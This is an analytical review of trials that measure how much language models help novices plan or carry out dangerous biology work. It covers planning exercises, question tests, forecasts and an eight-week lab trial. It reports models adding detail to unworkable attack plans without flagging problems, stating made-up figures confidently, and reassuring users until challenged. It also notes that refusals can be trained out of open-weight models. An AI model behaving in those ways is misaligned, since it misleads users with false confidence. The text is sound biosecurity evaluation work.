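In November 2026 Reflection, a developer of open-weight models (models anyone can download), published the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which describes a trial with people who had even less training. The 20 participants had no background in science or engineering and no education beyond undergraduate level. Each had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam, Reflection's own model, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model.

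The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would have been about 1.

Reflection concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial can't support this conclusion because it had no internet-only group. If people with only a search engine would all have scored zero, the participant who scored 56 may be the most important result. An attacker may be one unusually capable person, and the median doesn't reflect that person's score.

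The difference between the models may also come more from how often they refuse than from what they know. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, Beam scored 61% and Kimi K3 60%. But Beam refused 64.6% of a set of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. Reflection does not say that it removed Beam's refusals for the trial. This matters because a user with some technical skill can train the refusals out of an open-weight model.

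Comparing a new model with an existing one is reasonable for judging whether its release would make things worse, but small increases compound over several releases. If each of five successive models gave attackers 20% more help than the last, every developer could call its own contribution modest, but attackers would end up with about 2.5 times as much help as before.

### What graders found wrong with the plans

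No participant who wrote a virus protocol with Mythos Preview produced a complete one. The best protocol had two critical failures, and all but two had at least four. In the attack-planning exercise, specialists found technical gaps in even the highest-rated plans. Graders also noticed that the model often added detail to participants' unworkable ideas without flagging the problem.

Later models had similar faults. To test Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic had five teams of three people plan a catastrophic attack. The teams said the model had helped them moderately or a lot with most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers in related exercises found that the model tended to propose complicated designs rather than simple ones that were more likely to work, underestimated how often laboratory steps fail, and made arithmetic errors. In the chemistry exercises, it stated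 figures with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source or made them up.

A specialist might notice such errors, but a novice probably wouldn't. In September 2026 tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, while others carried them into their plans. The model was reassuring about practical obstacles until someone objected, then readily changed its advice. Anthropic's science fellows used it to design a harmful agent, and reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible. Weapons and biosecurity specialists also developed scenarios with the model, and judged their own work largely feasible.

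The operator's own knowledge therefore matters even when the model is more knowledgeable. People commonly have the impression that Mythos Preview helps most where the user knows least. One expert who tested it suggested that this may be partly because people can't recognise errors outside their own field.

Trained scientists seem able to use a model to work in a neighbouring specialism. In a harmless exercise with Mythos 5, pairs of a biologist and a language-model expert had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist did better than all three pairs with one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, teams with a specialist did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell which teams had one.

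The newest results, from November 2026, come from exercises with similar aims. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which covers one scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another about rare-earth elements. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic calls the model's failures of judgement subtle and pervasive. The reports do not appear to have been attack plans, so their feasibility scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

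### Why the results changed

Anthropic attributes the difference between RAND's result and its own mainly to better models. But other things changed as well:

| Model | Who wrote the plans | Refusals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models from 2023 (RAND) | 15 teams | In place | No significant difference |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Reduced for the biologists | Small gains, not significant |
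| Claude Opus 4 | 8–10 people per group | Removed | Scores 2.53 times as high |
| Claude Mythos Preview (virus protocol) | Biologists with PhD-level training | Removed | Scores about 1.7 times as high |
| Amazon's pre-release model | 139 people with a little biology | Not stated | No material uplift |
| Beam and Kimi K3 | 20 people without a science background | Not stated for Beam | Median of zero for both |

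RAND's teams lost time to refusals, but refusals probably don't fully explain the lack of a significant effect. OpenAI gave experts a version of GPT-4 that answered directly, and Anthropic tested a version of Claude 3 without safeguards, yet neither trial found a significant effect. Results also differed between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, although Anthropic had removed the safeguards from both. This suggests that the strength of the model matters, although results from groups of eight to ten people vary a lot by chance. For example, people using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors on average than an earlier group using Opus 4.5 (6.6 against 5.6), though they also had less calendar time.

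The trials also differed in scoring, as RAND's graders judged how viable a whole operation was, while Anthropic's gave marks for individual steps. A participant in Anthropic's trial could therefore gain many marks by filling in missing steps, even if one error would still ruin the plan. A model that is good at producing thorough documents will look more useful under step-by-step marking than when graders judge the whole plan.

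The available results aren't enough to separate these causes cleanly. Separating them would require a trial in which people with the same training wrote the same kind of plan with an old model and a new one, both without refusals, and the same graders marked all the plans.

### Whether the evidence justified the alarm

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues reviewed research on two ways AI might increase biological risk. Language models could give people information and plans, and specialised AI tools could help design new biological agents. They found that the studies were at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in method and transparency. In their view, the literature suggested that existing AI systems posed no immediate risk. They called for a clear account of how a model would lead to harm, and for tests that match it.

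This was a fair reading of the language-model trials at the time, because the classroom exercise had no comparison group and the controlled trials had found no significant effect. But RAND's trial was small, so the lack of a significant effect is weak support for concluding that there was "no immediate risk".

Later trials answer part of the criticism. At least one controlled trial of this kind has now found a significant benefit from models over the internet alone, but its participants were trained biologists writing a protocol. For people with little training, the evidence is still mixed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that models greatly improved novices' answers to biology questions, and it criticises earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. The hands-on trial with 153 novices found no significant gain on its main measure.

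Developers mostly test their own models, and they keep the marking schemes secret because a list of what makes an attack plan work would itself be dangerous. That is a good reason, but it means outsiders can't check whether the plans are marked on the right things. Independent assessors could check this if they had access to the plans and grades, without publishing either.

Some of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training build a weapon, though it did not claim to have shown that the model would. Peppin and colleagues asked whether anyone had demonstrated a risk. One can accept their assessment of the evidence and still think that precautions are worthwhile if they have few drawbacks and the possible harm is enormous. The case is weaker for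 precautions with serious drawbacks, such as blocking a large amount of legitimate biological research.

### Whether a graded plan predicts a real outcome

The grades are predictions that no one has checked against results, because doing so would require carrying out the plans.

The graders' estimates in Amazon's trial are open to some doubt. Technical experts and experts on terrorist operations separately estimated the chance that each model-assisted biological plan would cause mass casualties. The technical experts' average was 2.6%, and the operational experts' was 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues also cite a database of 89 past biological plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent. The plotters used an agent in 23 of them, and none of the 89 caused 100 or more casualties. At a 19.6% success rate, about 17 of the plots would have done so, and at 2.6%, about two. The comparison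 is rough because past plotters had different plans and materials, but 19.6% looks much too high.

A change in marks can also correspond to almost any change in the chance of success. For Mythos Preview's virus protocol, suppose that each of the 18 critical failures was equally likely and independent of the others. An average of 6.6 failures would then mean that about 0.03% of protocols had none, and an average of 4.3 would mean about 0.7%. Cutting failures by a third would make flawless protocols 27 times as common, though still very rare. At 1.8 failures, the level below which Anthropic would consider the result notable, about 15% of protocols would have none. The true figures depend on which errors are hard to avoid and which tend to occur together. Average marks could therefore improve for years with little effect on the chance of success before further improvement raised it sharply.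 Mowshowitz has a similar worry, and doubts that these exercises would give advance warning of a sudden improvement.

A plan with two critical errors isn't necessarily harmless, because real attackers could spend months on it, notice when a step failed and ask the model why. But Anthropic notes that the virus procedure is difficult even for experts, and that there would be a large gap between writing a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

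## Novices answering biology questions with a model

Unlike attack plans, test questions have known answers. Researchers can also put the same questions to people with a model, people without one, and the model by itself, which helps to show what the person contributes. Zhang, Knight and colleagues made all of these comparisons in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which came out in February 2026. ("In silico" means on a computer, as opposed to in a laboratory.)

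### The participants and the questions

The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, film and sociology, answered written questions over two months. They alternated between using models and using only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person's results in the two conditions. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one longer computing task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models.

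The questions came from eight task sets:

| Task set | What it tests | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with human pathogens | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory techniques | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Understanding papers, figures and DNA sequences | 1.5 hours |
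| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 4 hours |
| ABC-Bench | Biological computing, such as programming a laboratory robot | 5 hours |
| World Class Biology | Knowledge that only a few specialists have | 6 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | A design problem in several parts | 13 hours |

People in the model condition could consult several models and compare their answers. The models included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through. Once an hour, they could also ask Gemini Deep Research to search the web and write a report. People in the control condition had to switch off the AI summaries in their search engine.

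### How much the models helped

Novices with only the internet got about 5% of answers right, and novices with models got just over 17%. This is a large improvement, about three and a half times as many right answers. Zhang and colleagues describe the second group as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of answering correctly. A 5% success rate means odds of 1 to 19, or about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.22, which corresponds to a success rate of about 18%.

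The marking also affects how large the improvement looks. A typical question on the Virology Capabilities Test lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Novices scored 5.1% on this test without models and 27.7% with them. If every question had five statements and people judged each one independently, they would score about 5% by judging 55% of statements correctly and about 27% by judging 77% correctly. A moderate improvement on each statement can therefore increase the score fivefold. All-or-nothing marking may still be appropriate for laboratory advice, since one bad step can ruin an experiment.

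Models improved scores on seven of the eight task sets. On one ABC-Bench task the average rose from 17% to 78%, though on another both groups scored zero. Scores did not improve on Long-Form Virology, where people with only the internet averaged 58% and people with models averaged 53%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper behind the task, and they suspect this removed much of the models' advantage, which was finding the right source. Their explanation is plausible, but only 15 people did the task, and its instructions accidentally left out a required part.

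The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. They scored 27.7% against the experts' 22.2% on the virology test and 41.3% against 31.0% on the human pathogen test, but only 25.3% against 32.5% on molecular biology. The experts had no model and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes, so the result doesn't show that a model makes a novice as good as an expert with the same time and tools.

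The results on the written questions come from nearly 400 attempts by only ten people, most of them paid staff. Some participants in the trial had experience testing models or writing prompts. Other novices might benefit less from a chatbot.

### When the model did better alone

On several tests, the models scored higher without a novice:

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
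| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

Novices using models did clearly better than the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps on more open-ended questions. The evidence is weak, because the exam's questions are on the web and a few participants recognised them, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on this test early. The participants could also search the web and question several models, whereas each model alone worked from a single prompt.

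People did worse than the models they were using, possibly because they asked poor questions, accepted wrong answers or overruled right ones. The researchers didn't measure how often each happened, but they collected participants' notes and used a language model to classify them.

The notes include examples of poor questions. One participant got only generic suggestions on the virology design task until they asked for exact details. Another complained that a model looked for the best answers when the task was to find every correct one. When the researchers tested the models alone, they told them to find every correct statement, so the models may have had a clearer question than some novices gave them.

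Participants accepted wrong answers. When people with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without models. But accepting wrong answers can't by itself explain why people with models did worse than the models, because someone who copied every answer from a model, including the wrong ones, would get the same score as the model.

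One possible explanation is that participants overruled correct answers from the models. About 83% of participants with models tried to check what the models told them, and 52% expressed doubt about which model to believe. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, though this is only a correlation, and people may defer more on questions that models answer well. Earlier research has also found that novices can rely too little on a model that outperforms them.

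Some simple algebra shows when checking helps. Suppose that a model gets a fraction m of questions right, and that the user keeps a fraction k of its right answers and corrects a fraction c of its wrong ones. The final score is

mk + (1 − m)c

and the user improves on the model only if (1 − m)c is greater than m(1 − k). With a model that is right half the time, the user has to correct wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoil right ones. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the rate has to be more than nine times as high. So as models improve, checking by a novice is increasingly likely to make the answers worse.

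On the molecular biology test, the novices scored 25.3% and the models alone scored 49.2%. If the novices were using models that good, they must have lost about half of the models' right answers, and more if they corrected some of the wrong ones.

### What the operator adds

The argument that risk moves to misuse depends on the assumption that a person can supply whatever a model lacks. Answering biology questions is a poor test of that assumption, because knowledge is what a model lacks least, and an operator's motive, money and manual work don't affect the answers.

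Participants gave their best answer every half hour. On several tests, the scores of people with models kept improving as they worked, while the scores of people with only a search engine hardly changed. A model may therefore make extra time more useful to a patient attacker.

A person and a model working together don't automatically combine the best abilities of each. If the person has the final say on a subject the model knows better, the person can limit the result. This gives some protection against novices, but it isn't very dependable. People can learn to use models better even if the models don't improve, and copying an answer takes no skill. An agent that does the whole task also gives its user fewer chances to spoil it. Virus protocols that Claude Mythos Preview wrote without help had about as few critical failures as the ones trained biologists wrote with it.

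A typical novice may therefore get less from a model than tests of the model alone suggest. Trials with novices may also underestimate what a more skilled user could get from it.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test is the best known of these tests. Götting and colleagues introduced it in 2025, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, maintains it. Its 322 questions, some with images, are about practical work in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment might have failed. Many concern tacit knowledge, the practical skill people usually learn by doing. The test covers dual-use methods but leaves out overtly hazardous material.

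OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the expert virologists who took the test, even on questions in their own specialties. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, evaluated 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the test's text-only questions rose more than fourfold over that period, and o3 scored twice as high as the virologists.

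Scores have continued to rise. In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in SecureBio's testing, higher than any expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from June 2026, gives a score of about 54% for that model. Anthropic reported 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the model's system card. The developers and SecureBio may not run the test in exactly the same way, so small differences between these scores mean little.

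Many other biology tests have become too easy to be useful. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models mostly scored below expert level in early 2023 but have since reached nearly perfect scores on most multiple-choice tests of this kind, though not on the virology test. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that many test questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult questions thought to be relevant to real risks.

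A model that outscores every expert on a test may still need an expert's help. SecureBio's scientists found that GPT-5.6 Sol meaningfully helped experts with dual-use tasks, but that its judgement and perspective were too limited to do without human input. Written answers about tacit knowledge also don't show whether a reader could do the laboratory work. The eight-week laboratory trial tested that directly.

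### How experts translate scores into risk

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) about how much such scores should worry us. The participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised their estimates for various hypothetical advances in AI.

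The median expert put the annual chance at 0.3%, which would mean one such epidemic about every 330 years if the chance stayed constant. The median estimate rose to 1.5%, or one every 67 years, when experts assumed that AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants expected AI to reach this level only after 2030. However, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, tested o3 with SecureBio and found that it had already done so by April 2025.

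When a model passes a test years early, it may mean that the danger has come sooner, or that the test was a worse guide to danger than it had seemed. The result therefore doesn't establish that the yearly risk is now 1.5%. The experts' estimates are also hard to reconcile with one another. They gave a median risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, slightly lower than the 1.5% they gave for a high score on a written test, even though the influenza scenario ought to be much more alarming.

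In a later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts about a similar outcome, defined as at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Models had already matched the virologists by then, but the median estimate was again 0.3%, with no fivefold rise. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results of the laboratory trial, 26 lowered their estimates, nine raised them and the rest made no change. The median for all 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

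In the first survey, the experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. AI companies would keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect those models against jailbreaks, and the law would require companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and the sequences they request. Together, these measures lowered the median estimate from 1.25% to 0.4% in the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza virus, close to the original 0.3%.

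It is less certain that real safeguards work that well. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of trouble getting past safeguards, and concluded that current protections hardly hinder misuse. But many of the questions were about ordinary laboratory problems, which there is good reason for a model to answer, and participants may not have recorded every refusal in their notes. SecureBio tested refusals more directly and found that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of safe biology requests but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, compared with over 90% for the best-performing models. The full combination of measures that the experts considered is also not in place, since anyone can download a capable open-weight model such as Kimi K3.

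## The eight-week laboratory trial

The planning trials and written tests could not measure how much a model helps with practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt to measure this. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to try the kinds of work that go into making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus causes no disease. About half of the participants could use language models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

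### How the trial worked

No participant had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. But four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they were not a cross-section of the public. They received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing.

Everyone had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the group with models and 76 to the internet-only group. The laboratory held 39 four-hour sessions. People in the first group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. These models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group. They also blocked email and messaging, so nobody could ask a knowledgeable friend.

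The trial had five tasks. The first, a warm-up, was to measure very small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were cell culture (growing human cells and keeping them alive over several generations), molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA) and producing the virus. The last task was to measure a quantity of RNA. Participants received only the goals, so they had to find their own protocols, work out how to use the equipment, and choose supplies from a list that included useless ones. They worked alone and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

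The trial was easier than a real project in some ways. The laboratory was fully equipped, and the tasks were separate, so someone who failed at cloning could still try to produce the virus with ready-made materials. It was harder in other ways, because participants could not study at home and had to stop after eight weeks, while a determined attacker could carry on.

### What nine successes can show

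Only nine people completed all three core tasks. Four had access to models (5.2% of the model group) and five had only the internet (6.6% of the internet-only group). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because there were only nine successes across two groups of about equal size. If models made no difference, the successes would usually split close to evenly. If models doubled each person's chance of success, the group with models would normally have about six of the nine, but it would still have four or fewer by chance roughly one time in seven. If models made success five times as likely, that group would have four or fewer less than one time in a hundred. The trial is therefore good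 evidence against a fivefold effect but poor evidence against a doubling.

The trial gives better evidence about how many novices succeed at all. Four of the 77 participants with models succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13% for their success rate. Most people like these participants would not succeed within eight weeks, with or without a model.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models, which would have given a trial of this size a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the low rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could have swung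 the result. With two more successes, the group with models would have had a success rate of 7.8%, higher than the internet group's.

Full successes were also more common than the results for separate tasks would suggest. In the group with models, 16% completed the cloning and 18% produced the virus, compared with 18% and 12% in the internet-only group. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, about 3% of the first group and 2% of the second would have managed both. (Participants had to grow the cells before trying to produce the virus, so including that task doesn't lower these estimates.) The actual rates were 5.2% with models and 6.6% with the internet only. A few unusually capable people, who matter more for risk than the average student, evidently did well at several tasks, and they did so without a model at least as often as with one.

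### Where the models seemed to help

People with models did better on four of the five tasks:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |

The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of people without them. If models made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would occur about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance 2.5% of the time. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. The researchers did not correct for testing several tasks at once, but the evidence that models gave some help with cell culture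 is fairly good.

Because so few people finished everything, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. It gave a 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions are right. The upper limit is the same as in the main result by coincidence. The estimated probability that AI models help at all was 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less trust than one they had committed to beforehand. Even so, the results of five tasks contain much more information than nine full successes, and a modest benefit is a better summary of the trial than no benefit.

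The researchers also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. For each step except the last one in cloning, a larger share of the group with models got past it. Active Site's summary uses 17 steps, with the same exception. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so these results are weaker evidence than the same number of independent results would be. A calculation based only on the furthest step each person reached gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

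Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, which would make the partial progress important. Or they might be stuck at a step that no amount of time would get them past. The trial ended too early to distinguish these possibilities.

### How people used the models

Participants with models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph. A picture of sickly cells might have helped a model identify the problem. Heavier users did no better at cell culture than light users, but people who are struggling tend to ask more questions, so this doesn't show that the advice was useless.

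Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching someone perform sterile technique may teach it better than reading about it. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to think the models were less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had about three days to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with ChatGPT finished on their first attempt, compared with one without it. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished. Chemical analysis confirmed the protein for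 three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the other.

With groups this small, a first-attempt gap of that size in ChatGPT's favour would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck, so the final totals are a poor measure of what either group could do alone. The observations are more useful than these figures. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which often told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

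### What forecasters expected

Before the results of the larger trial were known, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks. These were the median predictions:

| Forecasters | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

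The virologists' predictions were the furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is for beginners. But their predictions imply that models would raise success by a factor of only 1.3, which is close to the estimate from the combined tasks. The superforecasters' predictions imply a factor of 2. The virologists overestimated novices more than models, though with only 17 virologists this could be chance.

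The ratio for the forecasters as a whole was 2.25, which is inside the trial's confidence interval. But the 27% success rate they expected with models is well outside the range of 2% to 13%. The trial therefore refuted the forecast of how many people would succeed much more clearly than the forecast of how much models would help.

After learning the result, the forecasters expected a success rate of 7% with models if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If a repeat found that 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, they would raise their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold effect in the laboratory would therefore only about double the estimated risk. One reason may be that the forecasts covered accidental releases as well as attacks, and accidents can happen in professional laboratories where no novices or chatbots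 are involved.

When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed success rates in cell culture of 53% without models and 58% with them. The models did rather better than planned, even though cell culture depends heavily on manual skill. For cloning, they assumed 58.5% without models and 85.5% with them, but the actual rates were 18% and 16%. This was surprising because cloning begins with work on a computer, where a language model ought to be most useful.

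### Bad hands or bad advice

Participants in the cloning task had to choose pieces of DNA from a list, choose a method for joining them, and then join them at the bench. According to the original records, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials, and 56 of those requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task. On those figures, nearly everyone who started knew what to use, but 44 of those 56 then failed at the practical work.

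In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND. They compared the requests with participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Many people whom the original records counted as correct had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and had then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore counted what each person used in their last attempt:

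| Stage | Original records | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Had access to models | 77 | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces of DNA | 56 | 33 |
| Also used the right method | Not counted | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 were trying something that could not have worked even for an expert. The other 17 had a workable approach but failed at the lab work. The success rate for the manual work may therefore have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of 12 out of 56, or 21%.

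The 41% is an upper estimate for novices in general, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and some of the 31 would have failed anyway. A wrong choice doesn't by itself prove that a model recommended it. But the conversations contain plenty of bad advice, and Hong and colleagues had also noticed that models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and suggested the wrong supplies. People with models requested materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to request the right ones. In *Bio hazards*, an article about the trial, Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says that models would quickly give plausible but wrong answers.

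In the internet-only group, 18% completed the cloning, about the same as the 16% with models. So the models' advice probably didn't leave people much worse off than a search engine would have, but they missed the advantage that good advice could have given. If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have completed the cloning, or 32% of the group instead of 16%.

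Even perfect advice on cloning could not have raised the rate of full success above 18%, because only 18% of people with models produced the virus.

The reanalysis matters because bad advice is a less lasting obstacle than poor manual skill. Developers can correct a model's advice for all its users at once, but each novice still has to learn manual skills separately, even with a new model. If the trial's reassuring result came partly from errors in mid-2025 models, it may stop being reassuring as soon as developers fix those errors.

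### Whether newer models give better advice

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial. One newer model, for example, recommends the right pieces of DNA and the right method. They also found that newer models handle badly written prompts much better than the mid-2025 models did. This could matter as much as the first improvement, because novices write bad prompts. They conclude that a trial with newer models could find a larger effect.

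Choosing from a short list is a fairly easy test, and newer models still do poorly on harder ones. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can design a complete cloning experiment. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that asked for a full protocol. With ten attempts at each task, it solved 36 of 50 at least once, but a user would still have to pick out the attempt that worked. Most failures came from omitting checks that an experienced biologist makes routinely, and few came from missing basic knowledge.

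Models have similar trouble deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to the point of a decision, then compared the agents' choices with what the laboratory had done. (This is a different test from LAB-Bench, which the novices answering written questions took.) GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge, but they rarely chose the right next experiment. The scores may be somewhat too low, because the laboratory's decision was not necessarily the only good one.

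Neither test includes a person, and a novice's project is much simpler than drug discovery. Together with the reanalysis, the two tests suggest that a novice in 2026 would get good answers to the narrow questions that people got stuck on in 2025, but would still lack reliable advice for a whole project.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The reanalysis is part of a longer debate about whether tacit knowledge protects the world from amateur biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who recorded oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, thinks it is a major barrier. Her interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, covers state programmes that failed despite having ample money, staff and laboratories, so they presumably lacked more than written knowledge.

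Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* explains that each step at the bench requires dozens of small judgements, which people learn through repetition and from mentors. Someone in an improvised laboratory might watch their cultures fail for weeks without knowing why.

The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway. It had an estimated $1 billion and a team of specialists that included doctors and engineers. *how to solve ai biosecurity* recounts that the cult sprayed anthrax from the roof of an eight-storey building in Tokyo in 1993 but harmed nobody. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, notes that even the cult's nerve gas killed relatively few people for an attack in a crowded, enclosed space.

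Aum's failure shows that money and degrees are not enough, but it doesn't establish that the cult failed for lack of tacit knowledge. A group can also fail because it makes bad choices at the start, hurries, or has nobody willing to tell the leader that something isn't working. A good adviser could correct only some of those errors. The cult's nerve gas attack was chemical, so it is weaker evidence about biology than the failed anthrax release.

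According to *Bio hazards*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also doubts that people who need a model's help can tell when its advice is bad. The 27 participants who used the wrong pieces of DNA are good examples of people who couldn't, but the problem shrinks as models make fewer errors.

SecureBio replied to the general argument in October 2026. Its scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written with four colleagues, argue that the term lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn:

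| Skill | Time a novice needs |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing a new kind of failure | Years |

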